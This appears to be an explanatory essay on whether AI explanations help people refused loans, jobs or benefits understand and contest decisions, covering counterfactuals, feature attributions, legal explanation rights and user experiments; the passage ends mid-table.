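# Do AI explanations help affected lay people understand and contest decisions?

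## Decisions, the people they affect, and the kinds of explanation they get

Banks, welfare agencies, employers and universities use computer models to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a benefit, a job or a place to study. Some of these models are formulas simple enough to work out on paper. Others come from machine learning, in which a program derives rules from records of past cases, and even the people who built the model may be unable to say why one applicant passed and another failed. Explainable AI is the field of computer science that tries to explain such results. Its explanations range from a ranked list of factors to an account of what happens inside the model. European and American legislators have given people who receive an unfavourable decision various rights to some form of explanation.

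The case for such rights is roughly that a person who knows why a bank refused her can judge whether the refusal was right and, if it was wrong, object and win a reversal. Each step is an empirical claim, and any of them can fail while the others hold. She may understand a clear explanation of a wrong decision but have nobody to complain to, or she may learn nothing from a letter and still feel well treated.

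### Subjects, operators and developers

A decision subject is the person a decision is about. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses the term for anyone affected by an algorithmic decision. Decision subjects normally don't use the system themselves. For example, they fill in a form and later receive a letter. The operator is the loan officer, caseworker or recruiter who sees the system's output and makes or reviews the decision. Fully automated systems have no operator. The developer builds and tests the model, often for another organisation.

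Developers, operators and decision subjects want different things from an explanation. A developer wants to find out whether the model relies on accidental patterns in its training data. An operator must decide whether to accept the model's output in a particular case. A decision subject has already received the decision, and wants to know whether it was right and what she can do about it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that the burden of proof also shifts. Developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable overall, and they have the data and statistical training to do it. When a single decision about a person is wrong, the decision subject has to detect the error.

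Most experiments on explanations have nevertheless tested developers and operators, or volunteers who play the operator's part. Much of the reason is convenience. Explanation methods began largely as tools for checking and debugging models, so their first users were colleagues of the people who wrote them. Operators are also easier to evaluate, since an experimenter can count how many correct decisions they make with and without the explanation. Decision subjects are hard to reach without help from the lender or agency that turned them down, and volunteers paid a few dollars to imagine a refusal don't experience the loss of a loan. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar pattern in human–computer interaction research, where work on correcting a system's errors has dealt largely with expert users. In one project they discuss, the psychotherapists who used the system were also the people it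 assessed, whereas loan applicants don't operate the systems that assess them.

Even the technical work that considers decision subjects has mostly helped them change themselves to get a better result next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, contrast this large literature with the much smaller one on showing that the last result was wrong. To explain the gap, they suggest that technical researchers may feel uneasy with legal questions that vary by country, and that decision makers have little incentive to give out evidence against themselves. But they put the most weight on the lack of a formal definition of contestability that engineers could work with.

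### One refused loan

Take a lender that scores each application from three inputs and approves at 60 points or more:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 0.5 × card utilisation (in percent) + 2 × years in current job

Card utilisation is the share of an applicant's credit-card limits that she is using. One applicant's file shows an income of 44,000, utilisation of 30% and three years in her job. She scores 40 + 22 − 15 + 6 = 53, and the lender refuses her. Her file contains an error that neither she nor the lender has noticed. Real scoring models are far more complicated, but a reader can check any explanation of this one by hand against its calculation.

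The explanation American borrowers know best is a list of principal reasons, the few factors that counted most against the applicant. Hers would list the proportion of card limits in use, length of employment and income. It would give no weights, threshold or figures from her file. It would also rest on a calculation she never sees, because which factors "counted most against" her depends on whom she is compared with. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule that governs these notices, accepts comparison with the average of all applicants as one way to choose the reasons. Suppose this lender's average applicant earns 50,000, uses 20% of her card limits and has spent five years in her job, and so scores 65.

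A feature attribution puts numbers on that comparison by assigning each input the amount it moved the score up or down from a baseline.

| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 44 | 50 | +0.5 | −3 |
| Card utilisation (%) | 30 | 20 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | +2 | −4 |
| Score | 53 | 65 | | −12 |

The three effects add up exactly to the gap between the two scores, but they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is instead an imaginary applicant with no income, no card debt and no time in a job, who scores 40, the effects for the same refusal are income +22, utilisation −15 and job +6. Both sets of figures are correct, even though income changes from a weakness in the first to her greatest strength in the second.

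When a formula only adds up its inputs, the arithmetic in the table is enough to show the effect of each one. In many models, the effect of one input depends on another. If high card use counted double for people new to their jobs, for example, the effect of each input would depend on whether the analyst first switched card use or time in the job from the average value to the applicant's own. Shapley values, a method borrowed from game theory, average each input's effect over every possible order. LIME, another widely used method, makes small changes to the inputs in one person's file, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results.

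A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have produced a different outcome, rather than apportioning blame. The applicant fell 7 points short, so the lender would have approved her with an income of 58,000, or with card utilisation of 16%, if everything else had stayed the same. According to Huang and Grote, counterfactuals have been the standard approach in machine learning for helping decision subjects since Wachter and colleagues proposed them in 2017. Software usually searches for the input closest to the real one that flips the decision. How to measure closeness is contentious. The formula doesn't determine whether 14,000 more in income is a larger change than 14 percentage points less card utilisation. A combination of smaller changes, such as an income of 50,000 with utilisation of 22%, also scores exactly 60. Six and a half years in the job would be enough too, but that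 doesn't help an applicant who needs the money this month.

Counterfactuals have the advantage of taking little computation and working on any model without access to its internals. They also require less of the reader. Huang and Grote cite psychological research that dates the ability to reason about how the past might have gone differently to somewhere between the ages of five and twelve. By contrast, critics of explanation rights argue that other kinds of algorithmic explanation require statistical literacy, which laypeople cannot be assumed to have.

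A lender could also put all of this into a plain-language paragraph:

> We could not approve your loan. Your application scored 53 points, and we lend at 60 or more. Your credit-card use lowered your score the most. You use 30% of your limits, while our average applicant uses 20%. You have also spent less time in your job than our average applicant, and your income is somewhat lower. If your card use were 16% and nothing else changed, your score would reach 60.

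A clerk might produce this text by filling in a template, or a language model might write it from the figures in the table. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the scoring model computed, which can't be judged by how well the text is written. A letter that gave her short time in the job as the main reason would read just as smoothly but would be wrong, because her card use took five points off her score and her short time in the job took off four.

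Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network that reads the whole application, including the bank statements and covering note. The network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units and stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, hardly any of which correspond to anything a borrower would recognise. The lender can still produce every form of explanation above, because each can work from inputs and outputs alone. A mechanistic account instead identifies components inside the network, typically patterns of activity across many units, and gives evidence that they cause the output.

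For the refused applicant, such an explanation might run as follows. A pattern in the network's middle layers, which grows stronger on files with signs of money trouble, was very active on hers. When researchers damp that pattern and leave the rest of the network alone, her score rises from 53 to 61. The pattern responds to her card use, but also to a run of small cash withdrawals in her bank statement. The rise in her score is causal evidence that the pattern affects it. The label "signs of money trouble" is less well supported, because researchers chose it after looking at the files that activate the pattern, using methods that need access to the network's weights. A borrower has no such access, and would need somebody to explain what a pattern in the middle layers has to do with her loan. The three-input formula would not need this kind of explanation, because the formula is already the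 mechanism.

### Four outcomes that researchers measure

A claim that explanations "work" can refer to understanding, to trust or perceived fairness, to reliance, or to success in contesting decisions. A gain in one is poor evidence of a gain in the others.

Understanding means knowing why the system produced its output and how it would behave if things were different. Some experimenters ask people to rate their own understanding. Others ask questions with right answers, such as which input mattered most, what the model would output for another applicant, or what change would reverse the result. For the loan, a good question is whether the lender would approve the applicant if she cut her card use to 20%, the average. It would not, because she would score only 58. Someone who had read only that card use was the main reason could easily get this wrong while reporting that the letter was perfectly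 clear, so self-ratings are a poor substitute for test questions.

Researchers mostly measure trust and perceived fairness with questionnaires. Trust here means a belief that the system is competent and honest, or a willingness to depend on it. Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or its procedure is, whether or not it is actually fair. Participants rate how far they agree with statements such as "the process was fair", often on a five- or seven-point scale, and researchers compare groups who received the same decision with different explanations. These ratings don't measure whether the decision was correct, so an applicant may give a lender's letter the highest rating even if her file contains an undetected error.

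Reliance is a behaviour, usually the operator's. In a typical experiment, a participant judges a case alone, sees the system's output with or without an explanation, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter includes some wrong outputs to separate overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output, from the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. A simple count of how often people agree with the system mixes the two. A loan officer who signs off the 53 without noticing the error in the file is overrelying, and the applicant is harmed as a result.

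Successful contestation is different from recourse. If the applicant pays down her card to 16% and applies again, she is using recourse, because she accepts the refusal and changes her circumstances. Huang and Grote call recourse forward-looking and contestation backward-looking, because contestation seeks to undo a decision already made. They define contestability as giving the decision subject enough information to use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They distinguish both from justification, which concerns whether anyone should be using the model on the population at all. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse assumes that the decision was valid, whereas contestation starts from the possibility that it was not.

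Lyons and colleagues think that to contest a decision, people need a way to object and a process of review as well as information. They analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submitters did not agree on what contestability is, but they agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals and that it requires the same processes as objections to human decisions.

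Researchers can measure contestation in a laboratory by planting an error and recording whether participants find it, choose to appeal, and cite a ground that would justify a reversal. In deployed systems they count appeals and reversals, and the success rate depends heavily on whether they divide reversals by appeals or by wrong decisions. If a lender wrongly refuses 50 people, 20 of them appeal and 10 win, half the appeals have succeeded but 40 of the 50 wrong refusals still stand. People also drop out for reasons unrelated to any explanation. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation decision. Many had trouble with the process, often because they had no instructions for starting an appeal or never received a reply.

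### What the law promises

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where Article 22 permits such a decision because the person consents or a contract makes it necessary, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has read this as a genuine right to an explanation. The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes based on an AI system's output. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person on whom a high-risk system's output has a serious adverse effect can ask the organisation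 that used it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only if no other EU law already gives her that right. The United States has no general right of this kind, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that turns down a credit application to send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or offer to supply them on request, and it is not enough to say only that the applicant missed the qualifying score. If the refusal rests on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and to tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it, but neither statute requires the lender to reconsider.

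It is now less clear when a refused borrower can start to use Article 86. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers to expect the right from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU published the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act and postpones the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. These include credit assessment, according to the legal news site National Law Review. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). So a borrower probably cannot invoke Article 86 before December 2027, though the Omnibus does not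 say this explicitly. Even after that date, the Act will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly, except that public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore stay outside Article 86 for as long as it keeps its present scoring model unchanged, and its customers would have only the GDPR.

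## What an explanation can and cannot prove

The undetected error in the refused applicant's file is her card utilisation, which the lender has recorded as 30% although she uses only 10% of her limits. With the right figure she scores 40 + 22 − 5 + 6 = 63, so the lender should have approved her. She needs evidence to get the refusal reversed, and most explanations are a poor source of it.

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes, and only contestation fits her situation. The lender could justify its formula as a whole by showing that it predicts repayment well and treats men and women alike, but this refusal would still be wrong. Recourse would get her a loan once she had raised her income to 58,000, but she would have to work hard to make up for a mistake in the lender's records.

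A person needs stronger evidence to get a decision reversed than to get it reviewed. Under what Huang and Grote call a triggering standard, she has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. Under an overturn standard, she has to show enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability by the triggering standard. They also expect lenders to resist, because a lender that admits a mistake may lose customers' trust or face a claim.

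### Which explanation reveals the error

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes the best-known case for giving people counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, and thought counterfactuals could do all this without disclosing the model's workings or anybody else's data. A person who learns which facts a decision depended on can check those facts and object if they are wrong.

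For the refused applicant, that works only if she gets the right counterfactual. "If your income had been 58,000, we would have approved you" is true of the formula but gives her no reason to suspect a mistake. "If your card utilisation had been 16%, we would have approved you" lets her spot the mistake, because she knows that hers is lower. Huang and Grote make the same point with Aisha, an imaginary mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. Such errors are more or less random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals can guarantee that an applicant gets the revealing one.

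The feature attribution gives her a useful clue. Compared with the average applicant, card use lowered her score by five points, more than any other feature, which should surprise her because she uses only a tenth of her limits. But she would have to know that the average applicant uses 20% to be sure something was wrong. Compared with an imaginary applicant who has no card debt, card use lowers everyone's score, so she would learn nothing from the minus sign.

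An applicant can spot the error at a glance in a list of the recorded values (income 44,000, card utilisation 30%, three years in the job), even though the list doesn't explain the model. Huang and Grote conclude that the lender would do better to ask applicants to confirm their records, and then to rerun the application if anything changes.

Selbst and Barocas (2018) had already noticed in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that the case for counterfactuals relied heavily on this kind of mistake. The one example in which Wachter and colleagues show a counterfactual leading to a challenge involves inaccurate or missing data. It doesn't cover a borrower whose file is accurate but who thinks the lender draws the wrong conclusion from it. According to Selbst and Barocas, Wachter and colleagues concede that such a person would probably need to understand the logic of the decision.

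The value of any evidence also depends on who reviews it. Wachter and colleagues describe four ways an organisation might handle a challenge under the GDPR: a person decides afresh and ignores the algorithm, a person weighs the algorithm's output together with the objection, a person checks the data and processing before the algorithm makes the new decision, or the algorithm decides again with nobody involved. An explanation of the old decision makes no practical difference to a reviewer who starts from scratch, but under the other arrangements it could help the applicant find an error. If the algorithm reran her file without a correction, she would score 53 again.

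### Intuition as a test of the model

A borrower whose file is accurate has to challenge the lender's reasoning, which an explanation only describes. Selbst and Barocas argue that people then use intuition to judge whether that reasoning is sensible, usually without acknowledging it. Their main example is a model studied by Caruana and colleagues, which predicted complications from pneumonia and had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can tell that this is wrong as medical advice. But the pattern in the data was real, because asthma patients watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster, more focused treatment.

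Selbst and Barocas distinguish two obstacles that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable if it is too complicated for anyone to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow it but can't tell whether the patterns it uses make sense. Explanations help with inscrutability but don't help much with nonintuitive models, and machine learning is largely used to find patterns that no human would have thought of. Suppose the lender's neural network marks people down for making a run of small cash withdrawals. The refused applicant can understand that and still have no idea whether people who do this default more often.

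Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they considered and rejected. These records would help a regulator decide whether a lender should be using the model, but would be much less useful to a borrower who wants a refusal reversed.

### Why a clash with intuition proves so little

Freiesleben and colleagues ask how much a clash between an explanation and a person's intuition proves even when the intuition is correct. Their answer starts from three versions of the same decision, where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse:

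normatively correct decision: 1 if she would in fact repay, otherwise 0

epistemically correct decision: 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

actual decision: 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

Here x denotes her true features and p(x) the real probability that a person with those features repays. The threshold τ is the level of risk the lender has chosen to accept. The lender can only estimate p with its model, p̂, and x with the features recorded in its file, x̃. A decision can therefore be wrong because the model is wrong, the file is wrong, or both.

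An epistemically correct decision can still be normatively wrong. If people like a particular applicant repay 40% of the time and the lender requires 70%, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid. For the refused applicant, suppose that the lender's formula measures risk perfectly and that 60 points corresponds to the threshold τ. The refusal is then epistemically incorrect, since her true features earn 63 points. It is also normatively incorrect if she would have repaid, but nobody will find out because she never got the loan.

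Both standards are the lender's own. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because most disputes never reach a court, and because a lender that takes its principles seriously should give way to someone who proves it has broken them. They then rank possible objections by strength.

| Level | What the person can claim | What can support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the fact that matters, such as whether she would repay | Overruling evidence |
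| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one that her true features warrant | Incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar to her | Counterfactuals or Anchors, plus a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for somebody similar to her, perhaps without changing any decision | LIME, plus a correct intuition |

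Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so the two lowest levels say very little about whether the lender should have approved this particular person.

To prove that the common explanation methods get no higher, Freiesleben and colleagues construct an example in which each applicant is described only by their true probability of repaying. The approval threshold is 0.5, so a lender should approve the upper half. The model is badly wrong. Its estimate rises to 1 for applicants at 0.5 and then falls again, so it approves only those between 0.25 and 0.75. Applicants count as similar if their true probabilities differ by no more than 0.1.

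Suppose the model refuses a loan to an applicant at 0.2, and a counterfactual explanation shows that somebody just above 0.25 would have got one. She objects that nearly identical people should get the same decision. That rule is sound here, and it proves that one of the two decisions is wrong. But the mistake is the other person's approval, so her refusal stands.

LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person, does worse. For an applicant at 0.6, its formula shows a higher number lowering the chance of approval, the reverse of the truth. The formula is perfectly faithful to the model, whose probabilities are wrong in that neighbourhood (0.9 for somebody whose real figure is 0.55). But the model's decisions there are all correct, because it approves everyone and they are all above 0.5. The inference also requires LIME's formula to fit the model closely, since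 a poor fit alone can reverse the direction.

Anchors looks for a condition under which a model's decision almost never changes. For an applicant at 0.55, whom the model approves for a loan, that condition is any number from 0.25 to 0.75. Someone who knows that a number under 0.5 is reason enough to refuse will see that this range conflicts with the rule. The model wrongly approves an applicant at 0.49, but it was right to approve the one at 0.55.

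In a more striking example, they trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on a real German data set of 1,000 borrowers, 700 of them good risks. The tree refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. It is hard to think of a good reason for that. Still, the example doesn't show whether the model was wrong to refuse the smaller loan or would have been wrong to grant the larger one.

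This tree was also easy to fault, because Freiesleben and colleagues let it grow without limit as an example of a model that fits its training data too closely. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. A competent lender's model should produce fewer such absurdities. When one occurs, it probably meets Huang and Grote's triggering standard, but it falls well short of a reason to reverse the decision.

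All of this assumes that the person's intuition is correct, and often it isn't. For instance, a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the older one can legally sign a contract. More income may not always mean less risk, because very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same limits to apply to mechanistic accounts of a model's internals, though they did not analyse any.

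### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal. The refused applicant has the most straightforward kind, an incorrect feature value. If she can prove her true card utilisation and the lender's own model approves her with that figure, the refusal is epistemically contestable. This argument assumes that the model is right, which the lender could dispute only by casting doubt on the model it uses for everybody. She needs the lender to give her its record of her and a way to run the model on the corrected figures, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

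Predictive multiplicity concerns models that disagree about the same person. Suppose that the lender's analysts could have produced a second formula from the same data, equally accurate overall:

score = 42 + 0.5 × income − 0.1 × card utilisation

This formula gives the average applicant 65 points, as the lender's does, but it ignores time in the job and gives card use very little weight. It gives the refused applicant's uncorrected file 42 + 22 − 3 = 61 points, so she passes. Analysts often end up with one such model rather than another because of a technical default or the random number used to start training. If there is no better reason to believe one formula than the other, the lender refused her partly by chance.

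Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a probability. Suppose the lender trains 20 equally good models, varying only such choices, and 7 of them approve her while 13 refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 7 of the models are wrong about her, so a model drawn at random from the set has an estimated chance of at least 35% of being wrong. They want lenders to report a figure like this to the people they turn down.

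The figure can't go above 50%, so it never shows by itself that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. The models have to be a random sample, because anyone who searches long enough may find one that approves a given person. The theorem also assumes that the applicant's file is accurate. The refused applicant's file isn't, so the second formula reaches the right decision about her by luck. An applicant who was narrowly approved may have just as many models that would refuse her, but she is unlikely to complain. Multiplicity therefore seems to be a good reason to review a case, and a weaker reason to reverse the decision.

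Overruling evidence is information that the model never considered. Even if the applicant's file had been accurate and 53 was her true score, she might have enough savings to cover the whole loan, which a formula with three inputs can't take into account. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this to a student accused of cheating who produces her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Their argument rests on the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They prove that an ideal model with extra information makes no more normatively wrong decisions on average than an ideal model without it.

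Real lenders don't have an ideal model, and this lender has no estimate of how savings affect repayment. The applicant has to argue that her savings matter enough and negotiate with a lender who is free to disagree. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this is hard to put into practice. They think lenders should be most open to negotiation when the model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the applicant.

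### Discrimination and other grounds

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, but a counterfactual can itself prove an objection of this kind. If a rejected applicant complains that race made the difference, "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" establishes that about the model. It doesn't have to show that the applicant would have done the job well. Huang and Grote think such a statement can be enough to demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if race was not the main reason for it and a smaller change, such as an extra year's experience, would also have led to an interview.

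Other discrimination cases need more evidence than a counterfactual explanation provides. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder whose results on personality tests counted against him when he applied for low-skill service jobs. The fact that a better result would have got him an interview matters to his case, but he must also show that his illness caused the poor result and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support him, which another candidate with the same counterfactual might not have.

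The right counterfactual is hard to get. Many are true at once, and those that help with recourse seldom help with contestation. Recourse needs a counterfactual about something a person can change, such as her savings, while contestation may need one about something she can't easily change, such as her race or age. A model might also favour white men without favouring white applicants or male applicants in general, so combinations need testing too. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three tests (each alone and both together), and ten give 1,023. An employer who chooses which counterfactual to send can pick a harmless one, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, cited by Huang and Grote, call explanation hacking.

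Huang and Grote also consider a model that is reliable in general but wrong about one person. In their example, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He receives a counterfactual explanation that he would not get this rating if he ate meat. The model has learned a reasonable pattern, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and iron deficiency causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He has a strong objection if he can connect his diet, his diagnosis and the model's pattern, but most patients would probably need a doctor to do that for them.

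### Letting people question the model

Since no single counterfactual is enough, Huang and Grote propose letting the person affected by a decision ask the model a limited number of her own questions. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test result, and then with a different race. Choosing the questions also gives her some protection against explanation hacking. To help her choose, the organisation would publish a model card, a short document on how the model performs, with a summary of the inputs that matter most on average. A case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge would advise her.

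The refused applicant could discover that her file contains an error with one query. If she enters her real income, card use and time in the job, the model returns 63, but the lender's letter gives her score as 53, so something in her file must be wrong. She might not think to try this. If she assumes that her file is correct, she could easily use up her allowance of queries on different incomes. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient who knows everything about his own life but can't tell the doctor which part of it is giving him headaches.

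Selbst and Barocas raise a different worry about letting people experiment with a model, that it might do more to "placate than elucidate". People who see only a handful of outputs tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits, in which a few inputs matter and each one always pushes the result in the same direction. That rule would be right for the three-input formula but could be badly wrong for the neural network, and the person would come away reassured but misinformed.

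Letting applicants question the model would also create problems for the lender. If the model returns exact scores, four well-chosen questions are enough to work out the whole three-input formula, and applicants could pool their answers. Larger models take more questions, but Huang and Grote accept that people could copy a model this way or infer private information from it. The number of questions allowed therefore has to be small, which makes it less likely that a person finds what they need. People who learn how a model works can also adjust their applications to suit it, which is easier for those who are already well off. The lender would have to pay case workers too. Huang and Grote don't estimate the size of any of these burdens and leave open how much would be too much. Freiesleben and colleagues, who add the expense of training many models and answering every submission, suggest that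 an organisation which can't support challenges perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

### The dispute over lay people

Some philosophers think the whole effort is misdirected, and Huang and Grote describe two objections. Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object that a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a much higher standard of openness than anyone now expects of service industries or public policy. Grote himself argued with Paulo (2025) that lay people lack the necessary statistical literacy, and that a reader also needs knowledge of the field. Taylor adds that explanations can miss the factors that made the difference.

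The lawyers Babic and Cohen (2023) make a related complaint in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, calling explainable AI "fool's gold" for legislators who want transparency. They prefer models that people can interpret directly, such as the three-input formula, though they accept that these may be less accurate in some uses.

Huang and Grote show that understanding a counterfactual is seldom enough to build a case, which weakens the usual reply to the literacy objection, that counterfactuals are easy to understand. Their better reply is that an expert such as a case worker can help, so the decision subject doesn't need to be one. They take this idea from Vredenburgh (2022), whose defence of the right to explanation rests on people's interest in speaking up for themselves in an informed way. They also point out a drawback of the sceptics' alternatives. Taylor would have institutions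 assess a model's effects on society, and Grote and Paulo would have independent bodies certify models as safe, much as they do medicines. Both could improve decisions overall, but neither would give a person who was wrongly refused a part in correcting the decision.

The literacy objection is strongest against explanations of the model and weakest against access to the file. The refused applicant can see from her card statements that 30% is wrong, without knowing any statistics. To use the result from 7 of the 20 models, she would need a statistician and a lender willing to train the other 19 models.

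## Experiments on understanding

Grote and Paulo object that lay people lack the statistical literacy to use explanations. This is partly a prediction, and researchers can test it by showing people an explanation and then asking them questions about the model. Most participants learn something, but how much depends on the size of the model and on how the experimenter presents it. Participants are also poor judges of how much they have learned.

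### Testing what people have understood

The most direct test, which researchers call simulation, is to give someone a new case and ask what the model will do with it. For the lender's formula, an experimenter could describe an applicant who earns 60,000, uses 40% of her card limits and has spent one year in her job. She scores 40 + 30 − 20 + 2 = 52, so the right answer is a refusal. In a what-if question, the participant knows the model's output for one case and has to work out how a change to the inputs would affect it. For example, the participant might be asked whether the refused applicant would get her loan if she used 20% of her card limits.

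Both tasks get harder as models grow, even when experts consider that type of model easy to interpret. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 participants simulation and what-if questions and counted the arithmetic operations needed to run each model. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The lender's formula needs six operations (three multiplications and three additions or subtractions), a formula of the same type with fifteen inputs needs thirty, and a neural network needs too many for anyone to do by hand.

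A participant can also get a question right without having learned anything from the explanation. Most people would guess, without seeing one, that a higher income helps a loan application. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) dealt with this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* by hiding the names of some inputs. They asked, for instance, what would happen to an applicant if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70, which nobody can answer from general knowledge.

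Self-rating, usually on a scale from 1 to 7, is much cheaper, and some studies collect nothing else.

A perfect score on a simulation test shows only that someone knows what the model does. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen et al. (2023) distinguish this from knowing where the correct dividing line between outcomes lies and from knowing where the model goes wrong. They argue that explanations can improve people's grasp of the model's own dividing line but not the other two kinds of knowledge, for which human intuition is important. Freiesleben and colleagues reached a similar view in a different way.

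### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth". People think they understand complicated things well until somebody asks them to explain how those things work, and then they lower their estimate. Psychologists have found this with bicycles, crossbows, tides and rainbows. The illusion is weaker for plain facts such as the names of capital cities, probably because people can easily tell when they don't know one.

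Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read feature attributions. Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 100), made the predictions after being trained on seven facts about each borrower. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked facts that lowered it, with stronger shading for larger Shapley values. For one borrower, having three or more dependants took seven percentage points off a starting risk of 32%. Participants could also load more requests or invent a borrower to see what the model predicted.

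The researchers asked people to rate their understanding after each stage. They ran the study twice, once with 107 people working alone online and once with 40 people supervised by a moderator over video call. The supervised group skipped the first stage.

| Participants rated their understanding after… | Online (1–7) | Supervised (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | |
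| exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| seeing the correct answers | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Both groups rated their understanding highest just after exploring the explanations. The average rating was then at least 4, which Chromik and colleagues had told participants beforehand meant understanding the relative importance of the inputs. But the online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. The online group's final rating of its understanding was lower than its rating before seeing any explanation.

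Writing an explanation was enough to lower the supervised group's confidence, as in the original psychological work. People working alone hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. A lender that sends customers a survey with the refusal letter would therefore be questioning them when they are most likely to overrate what they have learned.

Nobody in the study took the test without first seeing the explanations, so looking at predictions for a while could account for part of the small margin over guessing and part of the rise in confidence from 4.33 to 4.75.

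Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of what went wrong. They all noticed that the effect of one fact could depend on another, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. They built rules from only some of the facts, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and overlooked others, such as gender, that had also affected the result. Some assumed that increasing a value must always move the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they found a case where it didn't. Selbst and Barocas had predicted that people would settle on rules of this kind. Shapley values may make this easier, because each one is an average that hides the interactions between facts.

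The test was harder in one respect than a refused applicant's task, because the applicant wants to know about her own file and Chromik and colleagues asked participants about strangers. But to show that the lender treats similar people inconsistently, she would also need to know how its model treats other people, and she would normally have only one explanation to work from, whereas the participants had 16 or more.

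### Five ways to present an admissions algorithm

Cheng and colleagues compared ways of explaining an algorithm that decided who should get a place on a master's programme. They invented 100 applicants, based on a public university's statistics, and two of the researchers sorted them into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. They then trained a model on those judgements. It was linear, like the lender's formula, but used 15 attributes, including test scores and the strength of the application materials.

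The experiment compared four interfaces, covering every combination of two design choices. "White-box" interfaces had a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, with the cut-off points marked, while "black-box" interfaces gave only the attributes and the decision. Interactive interfaces let participants change any attribute and see the resulting decision, while static ones only let them scroll through fixed profiles. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the algorithm considered.

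The quiz had 12 questions. Three were about unnamed attributes, four asked which change would help an applicant most, and five asked participants to predict decisions. Cheng and colleagues also recorded how long participants spent on the interface and the quiz, and asked them to rate their understanding and trust. The averages in this table follow from the regression estimates in their paper.

| Interface | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
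|---|---|---|---|---|
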